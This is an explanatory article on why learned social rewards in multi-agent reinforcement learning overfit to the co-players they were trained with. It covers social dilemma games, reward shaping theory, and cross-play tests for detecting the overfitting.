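# Why learned reward functions overfit to particular co-players in multi-agent learning

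## What is a learned social reward, and what does overfitting to co-players mean?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When the agents' interests conflict, learning this way often leaves all of them worse off than they need to be. One remedy is to add a term to the reward, such as a bonus for an agent when others do well, or a transfer of reward from one agent to another. Researchers first wrote these terms by hand, but in the late 2010s they began using a second learning process to find them. A term found this way is a learned social reward. If it has been fitted to one group of agents, it may work poorly with another, a failure called co-player overfitting.

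### Markov games, policies and returns

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In most of the games below an agent sees only part of the state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, in practice usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For agent $i$ among $N$ agents, the expected return from a starting state $s_0$ is

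$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$. That reward depends on the state and on the actions of all $N$ agents, so no agent's return depends on its own policy alone. It also depends on the co-players, which means any other agents in the same game, whether their interests agree with the agent's own or oppose them. The co-players are usually learning too, so the environment that each agent faces keeps changing. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, list this non-stationarity among the basic difficulties of the field.

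### Social dilemmas and the games that recur

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if they all do. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a repeated version in which each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 points if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting therefore saves a player 1 point in any round, whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each loses 2 points instead of 1.

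A player may defect here to exploit a cooperator (0 is better than −1), which researchers call greed, or to avoid being exploited (−2 is better than −3), which they call fear. Either reason alone is enough to create a dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation still beats the alternatives.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real dilemmas extend over time, and that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not single actions. They proposed Markov games with the same mixed incentives, in which agents must learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. Work on learned rewards repeatedly uses three games with multi-step dilemmas.

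Escape Room, which Yang and colleagues introduced, is the simplest. Agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through the door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The best joint result is 9 points with two agents and one needed at the lever, or 8 with three agents and two needed. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to pull the lever, and Yang and colleagues' ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went straight for the closed door.

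Cleanup is a public goods problem on a two-dimensional grid. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect in a field. As waste builds up in a separate river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Someone must leave the field to clean the river, which earns no points. Harvest has no river, and apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets the chance of regrowth at 5% per step for a spot with three or more apples close by, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An agent that takes every apple in a patch is rewarded immediately, but the patch never grows back.

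Results for these games are not always comparable across papers because the setups differ. Hughes and colleagues used five players who could fine each other, which took 1 point from the player issuing the fine and 50 from the target. Yang and colleagues ran Cleanup on much smaller maps, with 50-step episodes and no fines.

### Why self-interested learners fail

"Self-interested" means only that the learning algorithm maximises each agent's own reward. Hughes and colleagues gave two reasons why such learning goes wrong. The first is collective action, because an agent gains little from cleaning or holding back unless enough others do the same. The second is timing. Selfish behaviour brings reward immediately, but the harm comes much later and is spread over everyone, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two.

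Recent measurements show that the problem persists with current training methods. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and similar games, with part of each agent's reward going to the others. The ratio in the table is how much a co-player's point counts for an agent relative to a point of its own.

| Ratio | Return in Clean Up | Return in Harvest: Open |
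|---|---|---|
| 0 (own reward only) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1310 | 393 |
| 1 (fully common reward) | 970 | 420 |

The agents in Clean Up earned nothing when each received only its own reward. Giving all agents a common reward helps, but it is not always the best solution. In Clean Up it produced little more than half of the best result, probably because an agent that receives a share of everything has trouble telling which of its own actions mattered, and can benefit from others' work without contributing. A common reward also requires that one party control all the agents, or that their owners agree to it.

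The table also shows that the right correction differs between games. A ratio of 0.25 has a large effect in Clean Up and almost none in Harvest. Guo and colleagues traced the incentives in the two games by mixing cooperative and selfish policies. In Clean Up they found greed, because once at least three agents clean, another agent does better by not cleaning. In Harvest they found fear, because a single selfish agent is enough to severely reduce everyone else's return.

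### From hand-designed to learned rewards

The reward that the game itself pays is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra term inside an agent, which training adds to the extrinsic one. The best-known hand-designed example for social dilemmas is inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues took it from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and adapted it to games that extend over time. Agent $i$ learns from

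$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0),$$

where $r_i$ is its extrinsic reward and $e_i$ is a running total of that reward in which older amounts fade. The smoothing is necessary because agents rarely collect apples at the same moment. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets a penalty for having less than others, loosely "envy", and $\beta$ a penalty for having more, loosely "guilt".

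The guilt and envy terms both improved cooperation, though mostly in different games. In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning. In Harvest, envy made the larger difference, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. The penalties offset much of the group's gain in apples.

Hughes and colleagues swept over a range of values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. When Yang and colleagues later used inequity aversion as a baseline in Cleanup, they kept the guilt coefficient and set the envy coefficient to zero. A sweep is feasible for two parameters but becomes impractical for many, and it can only search among formulas that a person has already thought of.

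This is the main argument for learning the reward instead. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) replaced the formula with a small neural network that turns all players' recent rewards into an intrinsic reward, and they set the network's weights with an evolutionary algorithm. The weights differed between Cleanup and Harvest, and they concluded that designers cannot always anticipate the best balance between individual and group reward.

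### Rewards for oneself and rewards for others

A learned social reward can take either of two forms. Wang and colleagues used an intrinsic reward, which an agent carries and learns from itself. Yang and colleagues gave each agent an incentive function, a learned function that rewards other agents depending on what they do. A central designer can also have an incentive function. A recipient is an agent whose learning is driven by either form of reward.

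The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a payment changes a game. Suppose one player pays the other $\eta_C$ for cooperating and $\eta_D$ for defecting. Against a cooperator, the recipient now gets $-1 + \eta_C$ if it cooperates and $0 + \eta_D$ if it defects. Against a defector, it gets $-3 + \eta_C$ or $-2 + \eta_D$. In both cases cooperation is better exactly when

$$\eta_C - \eta_D > 1.$$

The game is no longer a dilemma for that recipient, although its extrinsic rewards are the same as before.

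An intrinsic reward requires access to the agent's internals, because someone has to build the reward into its training. An incentive function rewards the agent from outside, so it can in principle influence agents that belong to somebody else. The giver then has less control, because the reward changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient learns from it, and the giver doesn't decide how the recipient learns.

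### The two-level problem

Learning a social reward means solving one learning problem inside another. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of all the policies and $\eta$ for the parameters of the reward. In the inner problem $\eta$ stays fixed while the policies learn under it for $K$ updates:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \lambda\, g(\theta_k, \eta), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

Here $g$ collects the learning steps of all the agents, each of which improves its own total reward, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The outer problem is to choose the reward parameters so that the policies at the end of this process do well:

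$$\max_{\eta}\; F\big(\theta_K(\eta)\big).$$

The objective $F$ counts only extrinsic reward. If it also counted the added reward, the outer process could raise its score by making that reward larger. The designer chooses whose extrinsic reward $F$ counts. Wang and colleagues obtained cooperation using the whole group's total, whereas Yang and colleagues used the giver's own return minus a penalty for the rewards it gives.

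The sweep over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also fits this scheme, with a person running the outer level. Evolution automates the outer level by trying many reward functions and keeping the better ones. A third method uses the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\eta$, taken through the recipient's learning step. It measures how a small change in the reward would change what the recipient learns, and therefore the final result.

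The outer process evaluates a reward function only through the policies that the inner process produces. These policies depend on $\eta$, but also on where they started, how long they learned and which agents took part. In joint learning, the reward and the policies change together, each fitted to the current state of the other. In separate learning, the outer process selects or updates the reward across many policies, so no single policy determines it. Wang and colleagues chose separate evolution partly to keep reward networks from "overfitting to specific policies".

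### Defining co-player overfitting

To make this precise, let $C_{\text{learn}}$ be the co-players that took part in learning the reward. Let $C_{\text{new}}$ be a group of held-out co-players, which took no part in it and serve only for testing. Freeze the reward parameters, and let $J(\eta, C)$ be the outcome with group $C$, on the same measure that the outer problem used. The gap is

$$\Delta(\eta) = J(\eta, C_{\text{learn}}) - J(\eta, C_{\text{new}}).$$

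Co-player overfitting means that this gap is large, so the reward works well with the policies it was trained with and markedly worse with others. But some held-out co-players may be less capable under any reward, and a gap that comes from this alone is not overfitting.

An invented case in two-player Escape Room illustrates the definition. Suppose an incentive function has been learning alongside a recipient that now always pulls the lever, and the function has stopped rewarding it for doing so. The pair still earns 9. A fresh learner, meaning an agent with a newly initialised policy that trains under the frozen reward, then takes the recipient's place. This agent loses 1 point for each pull and receives nothing in return, so it learns not to pull. The new pair earns at most zero, so the gap is at least 9. If the incentive function still gave 2 points for each pull, the fresh learner would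 come out 1 point ahead and could learn to pull as the old recipient did.

The natural test for an incentive function is to replace the agent that receives the incentives. For an intrinsic reward, one can either train a new learner under the frozen reward or place an agent already trained under it with unfamiliar co-players. These two tests may give different results because the second also depends on how flexible the trained policy is.

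### Overfitted policies and wrong objectives

Policies can overfit to co-players without any learned reward. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents which learn independently in the same game can adapt so closely to each other's policies that they do badly with other partners. Hughes and colleagues raised a similar concern about training a group on a common reward. In these cases the problem is in the policy, and further training with new partners under the same reward may well correct it. If the reward itself has overfitted, further training under it does not help, because even a new agent would learn the wrong behaviour. Much of the research on cooperation with novel partners that Du and colleagues review concerns policies, and its findings do not necessarily apply to rewards.

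A reward can also fail because the outer objective was wrong. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's individual return. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents with no reward network, whose total return was about zero. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks evolving selfishly. The reward failed even with the population in which it had evolved, so the failure was not overfitting to co-players.

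Conversely, a reward can do exactly what it was trained to do while the group still does poorly. Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could give incentives with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The incentives led the ordinary learner to cooperate, but the agent giving them defected against it. Their joint return was close to −3 per round, better than the −4 of mutual defection but short of the −2 of mutual cooperation. The incentives were trained to maximize the giver's return, and a more varied set of co-players would not have changed that objective.

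A reward can depend on co-players without being overfitted to them. The guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when a large share of their partners were also guilty, and were easy to exploit otherwise. This weakness comes from the guilt term itself, which makes an agent clean when it is ahead of the others but gives it no way to make them clean too.

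## Why does a reward learned alongside particular policies come to fit those policies?

In joint learning, the only evidence about a reward function is how well the current policies do under it. Four mechanisms can tie the reward to those policies. First, the policies produce only some of the situations the game allows, so much of the reward function goes untested. Second, the best reward depends on who learns from it. Third, a skilful policy can make a poor reward look good. Fourth, co-players affect the outcomes of an agent's actions, and a reward can come to rely on those effects. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from related problems, such as learning to predict a game's own reward, so we can only partly infer how they apply to learned social rewards.

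### Coverage

Suppose every agent in Cleanup that enters the river goes on to clean it. A reward for entering the river then has the same effect as a reward for removing waste, so the outer process has no basis for selecting one over the other. But a new agent could collect the reward for entering the river by standing in it and doing nothing.

More generally, the outer objective $F$ places no constraint on the reward in situations that never occur. Imagine that the reward function stores a separate number $\eta(x)$ for each situation $x$. If the policies never reach $x$ during training, changing that number changes nothing they learn, so

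$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \eta(x)} = 0.$$

A neural network extrapolates its output in $x$ from the situations that did occur in training, rather than storing a separate number for each one. That output may be reasonable, but there was no training data from $x$ to check it against.

Two studies from 2020 show what can go wrong. In both, researchers trained a network to predict the game's own reward rather than a social one, which let them compare its predictions with the actual reward.

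Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, worked with teams on a common reward, which makes it hard for an agent to tell what it contributed. One remedy is the difference reward, which subtracts what the team would have received on average if the agent had drawn its action afresh from its own policy:

$$\Delta R_i = R(s, a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, R(s, \langle a_{-i}, b\rangle).$$

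Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the joint action, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of the other agents, $b$ ranges over the actions available to agent $i$, and $\pi_i(b \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ chooses $b$. The formula requires the reward for joint actions that the agents did not take. For games in which the reward function is unknown, Castellini and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards from the agents' experience, at the same time as the policies learned from its estimates.

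Castellini and colleagues compared this method with one that uses the true reward function, in two games on a 10 × 10 grid. In a predator-prey game, where the team earns reward while any predator has the prey in sight, the two methods did about equally well. In a game where agents spread out over a set of landmarks, they did equally well with three agents, but the method with the reward network did worse in larger teams. The researchers then measured the reward network's errors on situations that the trained policies produced, and on states and joint actions sampled uniformly from all possible ones. The errors on the uniform sample grew with team size in the landmark game but stayed low in predator-prey.

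The proposed explanation is that learning the reward online together with the policies can bias it, because the agents' behaviour concentrates the training samples in one region of the reward function. The policies then learn from poor reward estimates and may get stuck in that region. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because the reward network might have struggled with larger teams whichever policies supplied the data. With five possible moves per agent, three agents have 125 joint actions and eight have 390,625, but the network stayed the same size and kept a learning rate chosen for three agents.

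*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) shows that a network trained on narrow experience can predict reward accurately on that experience by learning the wrong rule. In one of the paper's environments, a single agent moves across a small grid towards a goal, which appears in one of two corners, and earns 1 point for reaching it. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from the behaviour of an expert policy. Its predictions on that behaviour were accurate, but it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. This rule worked because an agent that reaches the goal covers it in the image. They confirmed this with images they made by hand. When they removed the goal altogether, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put a goal in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output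 was close to 0.

The wrong rule did little damage in a version of the game with two goals, where policies trained under the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained under the true one. The learned reward's values were wrong, but they were still higher when the agent reached a goal than when it didn't. Michaud and colleagues described a case in which the rule would fail badly, where touching a certain object removes all the goals. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object.

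They found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mainly on the score shown on the screen. Without the score display, its output became noisy, but a policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

A gap in coverage therefore leads to co-player overfitting only if new co-players bring about situations where the learned rule and the intended one differ, and the difference changes which behaviour earns the most reward. The two networks from 2020, however, had a correct value to match in every situation they were trained on. A learned social reward has no such value to match, and the outer process uses only the final result. Many different rewards may fit that result equally well, even in situations that the policies visit all the time.

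### Dependence on the learner

Wider coverage would not solve the whole problem, because recipients can respond differently to the same reward in the same situation. In an invented example, a giver earns 10 points if a recipient pulls a lever, and pays the recipient only if it does. The recipient pulls whenever the payment is higher than its cost of pulling. The table shows the giver's net return for three payments and three possible costs. The average assumes the costs are equally likely.

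| Payment | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.13 |
| 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 | 5.93 |
| 1.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

If the giver learns its payment with a single recipient whose cost is 1, the best payment in the table is 1.1, which nets 8.9. With new recipients whose costs vary, the same payment nets 5.93 on average, a gap of 2.97. A payment of 1.6 has no gap because it nets 8.4 with every recipient, but that is 0.5 points less than 1.1 nets with the original recipient.

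An outer process that trains with only this partner gains nothing by accepting that loss. Better optimisation would make the problem worse by lowering the payment to just above 1, so that a slightly higher cost would stop the recipient from pulling. But a little variety among recipients is enough to make the higher payment worthwhile. If some recipients have a cost of 1.5 and the rest have a cost of 1 or less, 1.6 is the better payment once the first group makes up about 6% of the total.

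The example also shows how much of the loss with a new partner comes from overfitting. When a recipient with a cost of 1.5 replaces the original one, the giver's return falls from 8.9 to 0. A payment suited to the new recipient would have netted 8.4. Fitting the payment to the original recipient therefore accounts for 8.4 points of the loss, and the other 0.5 arises because the new recipient needs a larger payment.

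Giving an agent an intrinsic reward takes nothing from the other agents, but making that reward stronger as a precaution can still do harm, as the fully common reward did in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments.

The recipients in the table simply do whatever pays. A learning agent gets there gradually, so its starting policy and learning rule matter as well. Suppose the recipient pulls with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter, and its cost is 1. With a payment of $\eta$ its expected reward is $p(\eta - 1)$. One gradient step of size $\lambda$ changes its parameter to

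$$\theta' = \theta + \lambda\, p(1-p)(\eta - 1).$$

Let $\lambda = 4$, and suppose the outer process evaluates the result after one step. A payment of about 3.2 raises the chance of pulling from 50% to 90%. If the recipient starts at 10%, the same payment raises it only to about 20%. Getting this recipient to 90% in one step would take a payment of about 13.2, which is more than the lever is worth to the giver. If the recipient could take many steps, any payment above 1 would eventually work. The best payment therefore depends on the recipient's cost, its starting policy, the size of its learning steps and the number of steps the outer process allows.

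The factor $p(1-p)$ is also close to zero when the recipient almost always pulls. A small change in the payment then hardly affects what the recipient learns, but the giver still bears the cost. A meta-gradient on the giver's net return therefore reduces the payment, which is one way an incentive function can lose a distinction it has already learned.

An experiment in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows how much the starting point can matter. Two agents learned by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates the estimates with experience. The first agent chose between a safe branch, which gave a reward of 9, and a branch where the agents received 10 if they both chose the same action and lost 10 if they did not.

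Some of the agents also received a potential-based shaping bonus, which affects learning exactly as a change in the initial value estimates would. Wiewiora proved this for a single learner in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several. The agents converged to the best outcome 72% of the time without the bonus, always with a bonus that favoured matching actions, and never with one that favoured mismatches. In that last case they chose the safe branch instead.

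All three cases used the same game and learning rule. A reward that works by nudging learners towards a good outcome may therefore fail with learners that start from other estimates. However, the bonuses were designed by hand and the game was very small, so the experiment shows sensitivity to the starting point, not overfitting itself.

### Confounded credit

Some methods select a reward function and a policy as one unit. For example, an evolutionary algorithm might copy whole agents, so that a successful agent passes on both its policy and its reward network. The reward network then spreads even if it contributed nothing and the agent succeeded because of skills it acquired earlier or a lucky start.

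To see what such a method selects for, write the score of reward function $i$ together with policy $j$ as

$$F_{ij} = a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

The first term is the average effect of the reward across policies, and the second is the skill of the policy. The third is the fit between the reward and the policy, which is what they achieve together beyond what either achieves on average. Selection by total score favours all three terms, but only the reward's average effect, $a_i$, carries over to a new policy.

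Differences in skill between policies can easily hide the quality of a reward. In an invented example that ignores the fit term, one reward function is 1 point better than another, and policy skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the method tries each reward with a single policy, the worse reward gets the higher score 44% of the time. If it tries each reward with 100 independently drawn policies and compares the averages, this happens about 8% of the time. This is one reason to keep rewards and policies in separate populations, as Wang and colleagues did.

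Differences in skill mostly add noise, which makes selection unreliable. The fit term biases selection towards rewards that suit their current partners. For example, the Escape Room incentive function that had stopped rewarding lever pulls scores as well with its trained recipient as a function that still rewards them, or better if the rewards given count against the score.

Meta-gradient methods are less exposed to the first problem. The gradient measures how the outcome changes when the reward changes, so the reward gets no credit for what a policy achieved earlier. But these methods still compute the gradient at the current policies, so the reward can become fitted to them.

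The case for this mechanism rests mainly on reasoning. Michaud and colleagues raised a related problem in evaluating learned rewards. When a policy trained on a learned reward fails, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the policy did not learn well. They did not measure how often this ambiguity leads researchers, or a selection process, to prefer the wrong reward.

### Co-players as part of the environment's dynamics

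From the point of view of a single agent, co-players are part of what determines the next state. If their policies $\pi_{-i}$ are fixed, agent $i$ faces the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $P$ stands for the rules of the game. New co-players change $P_i$ even though the rules stay the same. Research on learned rewards under changed dynamics is therefore relevant to changes of co-player.

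That research builds on a result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an agent's optimal policy stays the same if the added reward has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. Over a whole sequence of states, each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so no action can change it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make the learned policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) showed that certain kinds of knowledge about the dynamics do not widen the choice of added rewards.

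One consequence is that behaviour does not reveal which reward produced it, since rewards that differ by a shaping term lead to the same optimal policy. This ambiguity is a central difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explained why it causes trouble when the dynamics change. Suppose that in the training environment, action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to state $T(s,a)$. A learned reward that depends on state and action may then contain the term

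$$\gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

In training, this is a proper shaping term and does no harm. If the dynamics change, the action leads to a different state, but the term still assumes the old one and can make a bad action look best. A term computed from the actual next state would remain harmless.

The same thing can happen with a change of co-player. In an invented round of two-player Escape Room, for example, one agent can go to the door or pull the lever. Its learned intrinsic reward gives it 2 points for pulling the lever, which outweighs the 1-point penalty for doing so, and 5 points for going to the door. The 5 points correspond to moving from the room, with potential −5, to the outside, with potential 0.

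With a partner that always pulls the lever, the agent earns 10 + 5 = 15 points by going to the door and 1 by pulling. Without the 5-point bonus, the door would still earn it more, 10 points to 1, so the bonus doesn't affect its choice. With a new partner that always goes to the door, the agent earns 1 point by pulling, which lets the partner out and earns the pair 9 points in extrinsic reward. If the agent goes to the closed door instead, it earns only the 5-point bonus. Because 5 is more than 1, it will learn to go to the door, and the pair will earn no extrinsic reward.

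Fu and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by keeping the shaping term separate. In their method, a network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy in training, and the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. They built the discriminator around the function

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s).$$

After training, they kept $g$ as the reward and discarded $h$, which was meant to absorb the shaping. Their main theorem is that a reward that depends only on the state and produces optimal behaviour in the training environment will also produce it under any other dynamics.

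The theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that a chain of links connects every pair of states in the training environment. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that only a state-only reward can be correct under all dynamics.

Fu and colleagues tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy under it in another. In one task they moved the opening in a maze, so the old route no longer worked. In another they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows the average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

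| Reward used to train the new policy | Changed maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned, depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward performed almost as well as the true one. With the robot, it performed much better than the alternative but less than half as well as the true reward. A later extension of the method, *oIRL* (2020), still described learned rewards as generally entangled with the dynamics of their environment.

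In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) extended the approach to games with several agents and learned a separate reward and shaping term for each. In their formula for the probability of a sequence of play, the co-players' policies play the same role as the transition probabilities. The method assumes that the experts who supply the demonstrations have reached an equilibrium in which each agent favours actions with higher expected return given the others' actions. It also assumes that only one such equilibrium exists for the rewards.

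In a competitive task, Yu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.72 between the learned and true rewards, compared with 0.54 for an earlier multi-agent imitation method. These results show that the method recovers much of the true reward from one group of experts, but showing that the reward works with other co-players would require training new policies under it in a different group. The theorem of Fu and colleagues does not establish this either, because the rewards that Yu and colleagues learned also depend on the agent's action.

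### Where the comparison with changed dynamics breaks down

If the co-players are frozen and choose their actions from the current state alone, they are exactly equivalent to part of the environment's dynamics. Replacing them changes the transition probabilities, so a reward fitted to the old co-players' behavior can mislead in the way Fu and colleagues described. Even here, their requirement that a reward work under all dynamics is stricter than necessary, because it includes many changes that no co-player could cause. A reward for a particular action, such as pulling a lever, may still work with every co-player an agent is likely to meet.

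If the co-players are learning, the dynamics the agent faces keep changing, partly in response to what the agent does, so there are no fixed dynamics for the reward to be robust to. Devlin and Kudenko pointed out that Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find an optimal policy under these conditions.

A game can also have several equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a shaping term based on a potential leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, a result that Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) also reached. But the term can affect which equilibrium the agents end up in. This happened in the coordination game, where bonuses based on a potential raised the success rate from 72% to 100% or lowered it to zero. Such shaping at worst slows a single agent's learning, but with several agents it can permanently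 change the result.

The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state is also harder to satisfy in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reward depends entirely on what both players do. A designer can include the last joint action in the state, but then the reward depends directly on the co-player's behaviour.

The most important difference is that inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a true reward that already exists, while a learned social reward often has to change the best behaviour, as a payment for cooperating does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A shaping term is acceptable in inverse reinforcement learning because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For the same reason, a pure shaping term leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It can help only where a better equilibrium already exists, as it may when the players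 meet repeatedly. Devlin and Kudenko cite an earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which an agent with shaping led an ordinary learner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

A reward that can change a game's equilibria can also make them worse. Devlin and Kudenko gave another group of agents a bonus that was not based on a potential, with 30 points for entering the state where their actions did not match. These agents learned to mismatch, although they lost 10 points in the game itself each time.

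Removing the shaping terms from a learned social reward would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would prevent the error at the closed door in Escape Room, but the giver in the lever example would still offer 1.1, a payment that contains no shaping and is too low for a recipient with a cost of 1.5.

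## How can one test whether a learned reward has overfitted?

Good training results do not show whether a learned reward would work with other co-players. Researchers first encountered this problem with policies, and the measure they developed for policies can be adapted to rewards.

### The measure for policies

Lanctot and colleagues devised joint policy correlation to measure how much agents depend on their training partners. They ran the same two-player experiment several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced a pair of policies that had learned together. The researchers then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run and recorded each pair's average total return over 100 episodes in a square matrix. The diagonal entries are for policies from the same run, and the off-diagonal entries are for policies from different runs.

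If $\bar D$ is the mean of the diagonal entries and $\bar O$ the mean of the others, the average proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The main test was laser tag, a grid game in which each agent sees only part of the map and earns 1 point for hitting the other twice with a beam. The table shows the smallest and largest of three laser-tag maps, and two other games.

| Game | Same run ($\bar D$) | Different runs ($\bar O$) | Loss |
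|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

In Gathering, the agents collect apples, and in Pathfind, each agent earns a point when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggested that the loss was close to zero because these games do not require coordination, so it hardly matters who the partner is. A small loss in such a game is therefore no evidence that a training method produces agents that play well with unfamiliar partners.

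The loss also does not measure how good the policies are. When Lanctot and colleagues trained each policy against a mixture of others, the loss in Pathfind disappeared, but the new policies earned only about 91 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 106 for the ordinary policies.

The held-out partners must also differ enough from one another for the test to be meaningful. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, includes a check for this. Its developers trained a separate policy with each test teammate, then played every policy with every teammate. Pairs that had trained together generally scored higher than other pairs, so most of the teammates required different responses.

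Researchers still use such matrices to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, and some recent agents show almost no gap. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five independent runs did about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own.

A new random seed may be too mild a change to stand in for a real stranger, who would also run different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play, a training method meant to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. They wrote 22 implementations, trained eight policies with each, and discarded the 11 implementations whose policies did poorly even with their own partners. Among the remaining 11, policies from the same implementation but different seeds scored an average of 4.89 together,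 and policies from different implementations scored 4.85. New seeds were therefore a fair substitute for new code, at least for one method in one game. All of these agents were trained with Other-Play, so the result does not cover strangers with other goals or learning rules.

### From policies to rewards

In the adapted matrix, each row is a frozen learned reward and each column is a group of recipients. In this invented example, reward A was learned with group A and reward B with group B, and the entries are the groups' extrinsic returns.

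| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 20 | 12 |
| Reward B | 10 | 18 |

The diagonal mean is 19 and the off-diagonal mean is 11, so the loss is 8/19, or 42%.

The full matrix also removes a difficulty with the gap $\Delta(\eta)$ for a single reward, which may be large only because the new recipients are less capable. Each entry again combines the reward's general quality, the group's skill and the fit $c_{ij}$ between them. Every reward and every group appears once on the diagonal and equally often elsewhere, so quality and skill cancel:

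$$\bar D - \bar O = \bar c_{\text{diagonal}} - \bar c_{\text{off-diagonal}}.$$

If group B were less capable and earned 4 points less under either reward, the gap for reward A would rise from 8 to 12 and the gap for reward B would fall from 8 to 4, but their average would still be 8.

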